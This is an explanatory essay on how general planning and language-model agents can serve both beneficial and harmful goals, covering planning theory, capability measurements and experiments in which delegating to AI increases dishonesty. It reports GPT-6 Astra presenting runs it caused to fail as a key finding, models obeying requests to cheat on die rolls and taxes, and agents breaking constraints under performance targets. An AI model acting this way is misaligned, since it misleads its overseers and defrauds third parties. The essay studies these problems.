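# Dual use of general planning and decision-making agents: who benefits and who could misuse them

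## Planning agents and the two meanings of dual use

A planning agent is a system that takes a goal, predicts what different actions would lead to, and then chooses and carries out a sequence of them. Examples include the software that guides a driver across a city, a program that sells a pension fund's shares over an afternoon, and a language model that can browse the web, run code and send email. The goal comes from the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

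A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Planning agents are unusually dual use because planning is much the same whatever the goal. An agent could help a hospital schedule more operations or help a fraud ring call more victims. Better planning helps both beneficial and harmful users, though not necessarily equally. Which group gains more, and by how much, varies by field.

### The parts of a planning agent

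Suppose a cook wants to serve a hot roast chicken at seven. The *state* is the current situation, in which it is twenty to six, the chicken is in the fridge and the oven is cold. The *actions* are what the cook could do next, such as lighting the oven, peeling potatoes or boiling peas. The *model of consequences* is what the cook knows about what each action does. The oven takes fifteen minutes to heat and the chicken takes an hour to roast, so the cook has to light the oven within five minutes. The *objective* is the goal the cook tries to achieve or the score the cook tries to maximise, here a hot meal at seven. The *horizon* is how far ahead the cook looks. A cook who looked only ten minutes ahead would boil the peas first because they finish soonest, and at seven the peas would be cold and the chicken undercooked.

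The textbook version of the kitchen example uses symbols. In state s, the agent takes action a. The model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a reward function R(s, a) scores the step. Planning over a horizon of H steps means choosing actions that maximize the expected total reward, E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)]. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

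An agent can also learn its policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state, acts, observes the next state and a reward, and adjusts its behaviour. "Deep" reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which can handle far more states than a table. Such a system does not need a separate model of consequences. Its network may estimate how much reward will follow from each state, so that the prediction is part of the estimate, and a further rule then picks the action.

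The three systems from the opening paragraph all have the five parts:

| | State | Actions | Model of consequences | Objective | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route planner | Position, map, current traffic | The turns open at each junction | Predicted travel time on each road | Shortest total time | The whole journey |
| Trading algorithm | Shares left to sell, time left, current bids | Sell some now, or wait | Estimate of how far each sale will push the price down | Highest total proceeds | The close of trading |
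| Language-model agent with tools | Instructions, files, results of earlier steps | Run code, open a page, send a message | Regularities learned in training | The user's request, in ordinary language | Until the task ends or the budget runs out |

The fit is loosest for the language-model agent. A language model is a network that produces text, and a surrounding program passes some of that text to tools and returns the results. The user doesn't write a reward function. The whole objective might be "Find me a cheaper supplier", which leaves much open to interpretation. Accepting such loosely stated objectives also makes the agent general. A programmer has to alter a route planner before it will minimise anything but time or distance, whereas anyone who can type can give a language-model agent a new objective, unless its developer has trained it to refuse the request.

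### Reach and limits in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures language-model agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from the planning horizon above. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The paper estimates that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

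It is unclear how literally to take those hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best public models had already passed this range by March 2025, so it does not account for their later progress.

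A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

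Both figures come mainly from tasks where a program can check the answer, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning trains models best. Results are weaker where success takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. OpenAI found similar unevenness among its own researchers' agents (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Company figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) show that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained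 model).

The research group Epoch AI tested the agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a human would still have to find and fix the mistakes, some of which were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers in its write-up as a key finding about those models. But Epoch had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and the group now partly automates that step.

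*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models the following month. None met the employee standard, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the better Claude model's score rose 17 points between reports three weeks apart, while the score of OpenAI's model did not rise.

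Not every user needs an agent to meet the strict standard expected of an employee. A firm that sends a client one flawed report has a problem, but a swindler who sends ten thousand flawed messages needs only a few replies. Similarly, a trader can test a thousand strategies on past prices and discard nearly all of them. Such attempts take little effort, and it is easy to check whether someone replied or a strategy made money. The weaknesses that Epoch measured therefore probably hinder ordinary professional work more than some kinds of misuse.

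### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

The older meaning of "dual use" comes from export control and contrasts civilian with military uses. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut them for fighter jets, so governments want to know who is buying it. European Union law still defines dual-use items this way. The newer meaning contrasts beneficial with harmful uses. It spread through the life sciences in the 2000s, when biologists and security officials argued over experiments on pathogens that might help both vaccine laboratories and terrorists.

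Whether an agent is civilian or military does not determine whether it is beneficial or harmful. An agent that plans fuel deliveries for an army is military, but whether it does harm depends on the army and the war. An agent that runs romance scams is civilian and harmful. Export rules are based on the buyer's country and the final user, which makes sense when the danger is a foreign army, but export checks miss a domestic fraud ring with an ordinary subscription. From here on, "dual use" means having both beneficial and harmful uses.

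### Misuse, accidents and lawful harm

A delivery company's routing agent can do harm in three ways. The first is misuse, where the principal intends something illegal or harmful and the agent carries it out. For example, a dishonest dispatcher might have it plan a route between houses whose owners are away, for burglars to follow. The second is an accident, which nobody wants, such as the agent sending a van into a flooded ford because its map is out of date. The third is lawful use that makes others worse off. Suppose that every weekday the agent sends two hundred vans down a quiet residential street because the detour saves each of them ninety seconds. The agent is working as its designers intended, but the residents get the noise and fumes.

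Economists call the residents' loss an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Lawful harm can also be a transfer, where one party gains what another loses. A fund whose trading agent reacts a little faster than a rival's may collect money that the rival would otherwise have kept, with no change in what the economy produces.

Accidents are worth separating from misuse and lawful harm because the remedy for accidents can make the other two worse. Engineers prevent accidents by making an agent pursue its given objective more reliably. That reliability would also help the burglars, and it would send the vans down the residential street more often. The discussion below covers misuse and lawful harm, since accidents have a large technical literature of their own.

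Some cases fit the scheme badly. Two shops' pricing agents might settle on high prices without any agreement between the owners. The owners didn't ask for this, though they may not object to it. Lawful harm is the closest label, but it doesn't account for what the owners knew and what they chose not to look into.

### What people expected between 2017 and 2021

Researchers were writing about the social effects of planning software well before it worked outside narrow settings. In *(Automated) planning for tomorrow*, Geist (2017) considered the branch of AI that develops programs to generate plans for a given goal. He observed that its theory had advanced a great deal but its practical performance had not, and he described three possible futures. Continued stagnation could hold back AI as a whole, even as other branches matured. Modest progress would bring modest economic and military uses.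 Sudden success, like that of reinforcement learning in fields from robotics to finance, might bring the technology's full dangers and benefits.

The METR figures resemble the breakout more than either alternative. However, the progress came through language models, and much of their training used reinforcement learning, which Geist had cited as the success that planning should emulate. The rejected office work that Epoch reported suggests that the full dangers and benefits have not arrived.

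In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, both positive and negative. The rules on rejection were unclear. According to the conference's FAQ, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the others had one of around 100 words.

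Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, collected the 1,899 papers in the pre-proceedings and read statements in random order, stopping at 300, when further statements were adding little. A few authors worked through a specific case, such as parole decisions. Others named a broad field that their method might affect without explaining how, or focused on technical limits such as assumptions that might fail. Some wrote that the consequences depended on the application and so were difficult to discuss. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The respondents regarded the statement as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

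"It depends on the application" is an accurate statement about a planning algorithm, and it is also a reason to ask who has which applications and what each of them stands to gain. A hundred words at the end of a technical paper leave little room for those questions. The requirement got authors to acknowledge dual use, but it was a weak way to find out how benefits and harms would compare.

Whittlestone and colleagues discussed the subject at greater length a year later. They could point to only a few uses of deep reinforcement learning: choosing notifications on Facebook, cooling Google's data centres, automating parts of electronic trading at J.P. Morgan, and some robotics and manufacturing. They explained that the method worked best with a well-defined environment, a clear reward that the agent could not easily game, plentiful data from interaction, and a lot of computing power. There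 were few uses because real problems seldom meet all four conditions.

Much of their forecast has held up. They reported that several researchers expected deep reinforcement learning to become a key component of more general and autonomous systems, and it now drives the gains in coding and mathematics. The condition about rewards also still holds. Models in 2026 do best where a program can score the answer and worst where success is vague or slow to appear, as one would expect if a lack of clear rewards still limited progress.

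Whittlestone and colleagues' main worry about governance was human oversight. Most AI systems of the time supported decisions made by an identifiable person, such as a doctor or a stockbroker, so a human could check each one. An agent that adjusts a building's energy use makes too many small decisions for that. They suggested reviewing decisions afterwards, monitoring the system as it runs, or building in limits that switch it off and alert someone. These measures all work best against accidents. If the overseer is the principal and wants the harm, they accomplish nothing, and any check has to come from somebody else, such as the developer, a bank or the police.

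They also expected economic pressure to hand more decisions to agents rather than wait for slow human input. This has happened at OpenAI, where Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. No one could check that much work step by step. The company maintains that humans are still central to AI development.

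## Why the same planner can serve any goal

Once someone has expressed a goal as a score, a planner searches for actions that raise the score, whether the goal is good or bad.

### The Bellman equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the standard form of this calculation in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

As before, s is the state, a the action, s′ a possible next state, R the reward and P the probability of reaching s′. Σ sums over all possible next states. V(s), the value of a state, is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

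In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step is likely to lead. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program can solve it by repetition. It starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand side for each state, and repeats with the results until the values barely change. In each state, the policy is to take the action with the largest total in the brackets.

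The objective enters the equation only through R. P describes how the world responds to actions, and the planner searches for the best action in the same way for any R. A user can therefore give the planner a new goal by replacing only R and running the program again. Language-model agents don't solve the equation explicitly, but they separate the goal from the planner in a similar way, since the user's request changes from one task to the next while the network stays the same.

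### Three routes to a port

Suppose three roads lead to a port, and officials inspect some of the vehicles on two of them. A lower score is better, so R is the negative of the score.

| Route | Minutes | Chance of inspection | Score: time only | Score: time plus 100 × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 45 | 0.1 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A planner that minimises time picks A. A planner that minimises time plus 100 times the chance of inspection picks B. Only the objective differs, while the roads, probabilities and search are the same. The weight of 100 means the driver would accept 100 extra minutes to avoid an inspection that was otherwise certain. The planner would still pick A with any weight below 37.5, and it would pick C with any weight above 150.

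A smuggler or a driver carrying vaccines that would spoil if an official held the refrigerator doors open might have the second objective. The planner cannot distinguish between them because the score is the same for both.

The example assumes that the planner can already estimate the chances of inspection. An ordinary route planner predicts travel times but not inspections, so a smuggler who changed its objective would also have to extend its model to cover them. How well the same planner can serve a new goal therefore depends on how much of the world its model covers.

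### Learning about the world before knowing the goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn P before it receives a goal. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around an unfamiliar environment and records what each action leads to, without receiving any rewards. In the planning phase, it can collect no more data and receives a reward function, possibly one designed to be as difficult as possible.

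They prove that, with high probability, the data from exploration is enough to compute near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions. A policy is near-optimal if its expected total reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. The number of exploration episodes needed grows roughly as H⁵S²A/ε², where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode.

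To explore, the algorithm sets a temporary goal for each state and time step, with a reward only for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and counts the outcomes. If an action led from one state to another in 30 tries out of 100, it estimates that probability as 0.3. Estimates remain poor for states that are nearly impossible to reach, but these states hardly matter, because the agent would almost never reach them and every reward lies between 0 and 1. A policy's estimated value is therefore close to its true value under every reward function, so a plan that works well in the estimated world also works well in the real one.

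An agent has to explore more when it doesn't know the goal. Learning for one known goal takes a number of episodes proportional to S, the number of states, while learning for every goal takes a number proportional to S². In a world of 1,000 states, that is about 1,000 times as much exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes later algorithms that need fewer episodes when the horizon is long. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), exploring without a goal is no harder than exploring with one in linear Markov decision processes, where the probabilities and rewards are linear functions of a known list of features. Jin and colleagues' theorem covers only worlds small enough to write out as a table, so it shows that goal-free learning can work but not how much data a real agent would need.

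It is difficult to avoid the problem by training an agent only on legitimate goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that is competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of P, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

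Their proof recovers the estimate from the agent's behaviour alone. It gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where the two options are incompatible. The agent's first move reveals which option it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the underlying probability. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, for goals made up of as many as n sub-goals. Then the error in each recovered probability is at most

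√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. Longer tasks therefore require better knowledge of the world. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simpler version of the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

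Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective. If so, a developer who trains an agent to run long and varied legitimate projects also gives it much of the knowledge that an illegitimate project in the same environment would need. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model, and a far-sighted one need not learn about rare events, which could include inspections on a quiet road. Their proof also assumes the agent can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

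Robots can already switch goals in this way. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy to control a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and without task rewards. Training also produced a numerical summary of each body position. To set a task, an operator writes a reward function, and the program averages the summaries of stored positions, weighting each by its reward. The policy takes the resulting list of numbers as its task input and needs no retraining. The robot walked at requested speeds, sat, crouched and raised its arms. When the researchers added two reward functions, it walked backwards with its arms up.

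BFM-Zero cannot serve every goal. The robot's repertoire depends on the recorded human movements used in training, and built-in penalties discourage movements that might damage it, such as pushing a joint to its limit. These penalties apply whatever reward the operator supplies. A developer can therefore make part of the objective permanent, at least for users who cannot retrain the policy.

### Reversed objectives and ReBeL's missing poker code

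*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a coding error reversed the objective of a language model being trained to write text with positive sentiment. The error flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But it also flipped the sign of a penalty related to natural language, so the output stayed fluent and was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

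Others have reversed an objective on purpose. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) addresses the possibility that software for finding medicines could be used to find harmful compounds instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how a thought experiment about optimising for harm became a computational proof. Such software searches for molecules rather than sequences of actions, but like a planner, it has an objective that a user can change.

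Researchers who foresee misuse of this kind have to decide what to publish. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues faced that decision with ReBeL, a game-playing system they built at Facebook and described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). Earlier systems for chess and Go assumed that both players could see the whole board. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. ReBeL therefore treats the players' beliefs about each other's cards as part of the state. It learns by playing against itself and searches ahead from the current beliefs. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

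ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, over 7,500 hands, and never took more than five seconds over a decision. It also used far less expert knowledge of poker than earlier programs. The paper's broader-impact section lists auctions, negotiations, cybersecurity and vehicle navigation as possible applications, and cheating in games such as poker as the most immediate risk. Superhuman poker programs already existed, but they generally assumed particular bet sizes or numbers of chips, and retraining them during a game would have taken too long. ReBeL could adapt to different ones in seconds, which would make it more useful to a cheat at a real table.

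Partly for this reason, the researchers withheld the poker code. They instead released a version for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game which they considered easier to study and which people play less competitively. The paper still explains the general algorithm and includes pseudocode. A capable team could rebuild the poker player, though generating the training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. The decision protected poker sites mainly from people who lacked skill or computing power, and it let other researchers study the method. Withholding the code did little to restrict applications in negotiation and cybersecurity, which would need new models and objectives anyway.

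### Refusals and harmless-looking steps

Developers train language models to refuse certain goals, a restriction the Bellman equation lacks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent from the request, then either comply fully or refuse. Two requests for the same information could get opposite responses if one sounded more suspicious.

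OpenAI shifted the focus of GPT-5's safety training from the user's intent to the content of the answer. Each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. For requests about wrongdoing, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview may pass where detailed instructions would not. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT users, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety on malicious requests about the same.

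Dual-use requests remain difficult for models to handle safely. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. It also included four rewordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For the other 25%, safety depended on the wording.

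Keeping an answer general did not make it safe. A language model grader judged 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The rate fell to 19% when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. These percentages are approximate because the grader disagreed with human raters most about the harm in answers to ambiguous requests.

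The models handled requests for plans and procedures among the most consistently, and had more trouble with explanations and troubleshooting. That is mildly reassuring for planning agents, since a request for a complete harmful plan is relatively easy to recognise. But the test used single text requests, and an agent works through many steps. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a chain of actions can cause severe damage even when each action appears harmless. The dishonest dispatcher could ask for a list of customers who have paused their deliveries and later, in a separate session, for the shortest route between some addresses. An honest dispatcher makes both requests every week, so to refuse to help with the burglary, the agent would have to connect the two requests and infer what the dispatcher intends. That raises questions of monitoring and privacy,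 which belong with the discussion of controls.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) observe in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that email, code execution and web browsing serve both legitimate and harmful tasks. They ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed, with agreement of 0.10 where 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the benchmarks covered different risks, but a model that scores well on one may not be the best at refusing harmful goals in general. Refusal training makes language-model agents less neutral about goals than a route planner, but how much less depends on the model, the wording of the request and how the user divides up the task.

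### Is planning technology neutral?

The same planner can serve different goals because the search based on the Bellman equation works for any reward function. This supports a limited version of the claim that technology is neutral, which often means that it has no purpose of its own and that responsibility lies with whoever uses it. But a planner needs a goal that someone can score. Profit and stolen money are easy to count, while the quality of an education is not, so planners tend to be more useful to people who want money than to people who want to teach well.

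Even when a planner is equally usable for every goal, it can help some users more than others, and a user with more to lose from a bad choice can gain more. Suppose that without a planner both drivers in the earlier example would choose a road at random. The driver who cares only about time would average 45 minutes, and the planner cuts this to 30, a gain of 15. The driver who gives inspection a weight of 100 would average a score of 65, and the planner cuts this to 55, a gain of 10. But if that driver gave inspection a weight of 200, the planner would pick C and the gain would be 25.

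Legitimate users usually have better data and more money for computing and staff. An honest haulier can buy traffic records and ask officials about inspections, whereas a smuggler may have to learn the inspection rate by losing cargo. If the smuggler wrongly believed that the chance of inspection on route A was 0.1, the planner would pick A, which has a true score of 80, and the smuggler would have done better to choose at random.

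The law also gives legitimate users more options. A company can advertise, borrow from a bank and sue a supplier who fails to deliver. A criminal group has to stay hidden and cannot take a dishonest partner to court. In the equation, the group can choose from only a subset of the actions, so its maximum can never be higher than the maximum over the full set. A planner can help the group choose the best action available to it, but the group still cannot carry out many profitable plans that depend on trust or publicity.

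These handicaps do not guarantee that legitimate users gain more than criminals. A hospital has to test a new scheduling agent, protect patients' records and answer for the agent's mistakes, while a fraud ring can skip the tests and leave its victims with the losses. Agents might also reduce a gang's need for human accomplices by writing messages and keeping accounts. Accomplices can steal the proceeds or talk to the police, and the gang has no contract it can enforce against them. A company that already has reliable employees and enforceable contracts would benefit less in this respect.

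## Why people order more cheating when they can delegate it

Delegation can weaken two restraints on wrongdoing. The first is that people sometimes refuse dishonest orders. A gang that replaces its accomplices with an agent does not have to win them over. The second is that the principal may feel uncomfortable giving such an order. Psychologists call this discomfort a moral cost, and it arises because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest and dislike others seeing them that way.

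Professional fraudsters have presumably got used to the guilt of cheating. Guilt probably restrains a much larger group of people, who would never join a fraud ring but might pad an insurance claim if they could do it without feeling like liars. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that measured both restraints.

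### Ten die rolls and a dial

The first experiments used a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could gain a participant at most 25 cents.

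In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to instruct a simple program to report for them, and each group gave its instructions in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | Entered each result | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
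| Training data | Picked one of three example records: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%. A rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" is an explicit instruction to lie, yet people wrote such rules more often than they lied when reporting rolls themselves. Delegating the task seems to have made cheating easier even when the instructions were unambiguous.

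In study 2, participants in the delegation groups could either instruct the program or report for themselves. About half delegated, regardless of the method of instruction, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates as in study 1. Dishonest people choosing to delegate cannot explain the results of study 1, because its participants could not choose whether to delegate.

The dial did encourage cheating, but the fall in honesty from 75% to 15% may exaggerate how much. Only the accuracy end of the dial counted as honest, and the five middle positions all counted as partial cheating, so even a slightly greedy setting was dishonest by this measure. Someone who turned the dial at random would land on the honest setting one time in seven, or 14%. But the participants were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence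 can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

### Why goal-setting showed the most cheating

Köbis and colleagues attribute the extra cheating to plausible deniability, meaning that someone can profit from a lie and still give an innocent account of what they asked for. A person who writes rules has to spell out each false report, while a person who sets the dial says only how much profit matters. In the experiment, the dial set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to it, so anyone using the dial did not have to decide which rolls to misreport.

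Most people who chose a dishonest training record probably knew roughly what they would get, even though they could deny it. When the researchers showed the three records to a separate group, the most common prediction of how each would make the program behave was correct.

A goal is also the natural way to instruct a planning agent, and a planner would pursue profit further than the experiment's simple program did. Suppose the true roll is x and the planner can report any number from 1 to 6. If its objective is profit alone, it reports 6 every time. If the objective also includes a penalty of c cents for each false report, the planner lies only when 6 − x is greater than c. With a penalty of four cents, it would misreport only the two 1s among the experiment's ten rolls. With a penalty above five cents, it would never lie. A principal can therefore get dishonest reports just by leaving honesty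 out of the objective. That omission is easier to excuse than an order to lie, and honest managers also say "maximise profit".

Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing case in which algorithms told to maximise profit prompted drivers to move elsewhere. This created a shortage that raised fares, though the company may never have asked for one.

Deniability does not explain everything. Ordinary language can be as vague as a dial, but when participants wrote instructions in their own words, they asked for dishonesty in only about 25% of cases by their own account, much as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. One likely reason is that the researchers asked participants to write how the agent should report the rolls, which encourages rule-like instructions. The dial may also have suggested that profit was an acceptable choice by offering it as a setting. People might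 cheat more with open-ended requests like "Get me the biggest refund you can", which are closer to the dial than to the rules, but the experiments did not compare such requests with instructions on how to report.

### The same orders for people and machines

Study 3 tested whether human agents and GPT-4 would carry out instructions to cheat. The researchers asked 390 people to write one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model, and found no evidence that they asked the machine for more cheating. Another 975 people then acted as agents. They did not know whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine, and they could earn five cents for each report that matched what the instruction's writer wanted. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4.

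People and machines almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, 42% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the institute's summary. In a further test that used only the instructions written for machines, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would have more than doubled full cheating, even if the principals' requests had stayed the same.

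Study 4 repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross, so this time a lie cost a charity money. Principals did ask machines for slightly more cheating here. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. Of the 1,390 instructions, 145 asked the agent to declare nothing at all. In a working-paper version of the study, Köbis and colleagues show how the agents responded to those 145:

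| Agent | Declared all income | Declared some | Declared none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human and machine agents were equally likely to declare all the income. But many of the people followed the order to cheat only partly and declared some of the income, which the machines rarely did. So in this experiment, human reluctance reduced the size of the tax fraud more than its frequency.

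The researchers also tried to reduce cheating by adding reminders, called guardrails, to the model's instructions. One stated that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one called inaccurate reporting of the die roll a form of dishonesty. The third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. The researchers placed each reminder either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that users normally do not see, or at the end of the user's message.

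In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations of reminder and placement. The three other models mostly kept cheating unless the user's message ended with an outright ban. In the tax task, five combinations reduced cheating overall, but the specific reminder had no detectable effect in the system prompt. The ban in the user's message again worked best. The other two reminders also made every model except Llama mostly honest when they were placed in the user's message.

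The most effective guardrail, a ban on the specific kind of cheating, is also the hardest to use widely. A company could attach bans to every message automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. And a principal who runs Llama on their own computer can leave the bans out.

### From small change to crime

The experiments involved only pennies, nobody risked punishment, and cheating in the die-roll task took money only from the research budget. In the tax version, cheating hurt a victim that participants strongly supported when asked, and the gap between human and machine agents remained. Behaviour in the die-roll task also predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But these are mostly minor offences by people who don't think of themselves as criminals. The experiments are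 therefore better evidence that delegation will increase padded claims and undeclared income than that it will increase organised fraud.

It is hard to tell how larger stakes would change the results, because they would make cheating more tempting but also harder to excuse. Köbis and colleagues also point out that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than instructing a person, which could deter people who would risk their careers by cheating.

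The human agents also had unusually little to lose by refusing. Refusal cost them a bonus of at most 50 cents in the die-roll task and one dollar in the tax task, whereas a bookkeeper who refuses a manager's order might lose a job. Real employees may therefore obey dishonest orders more often than the 42% in the experiment. If so, replacing them with machines would make less difference than the figures suggest.

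Members of a fraud ring are already willing to cheat, so only an agent's refusal can restrain them. Their own reluctance also restrains ordinary users, but convenience makes delegating easier. Even if people asked machines for no more cheating than they ask of other people, cheap agents would let them delegate more often and so give more dishonest orders in total. However, 74% of participants in studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest making that the default and avoiding interfaces that let users claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions.

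### Whether newer models refuse

The four language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Later models refuse blatant requests much more often, though the improvement is uneven. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the tasks without any trick to get round its training. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested newer models on 50 AgentHarm tasks and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints when it has a performance target to meet. Lower figures are better on both.

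| Model | Unsafe results on AgentHarm | Serious violations on ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 67% |

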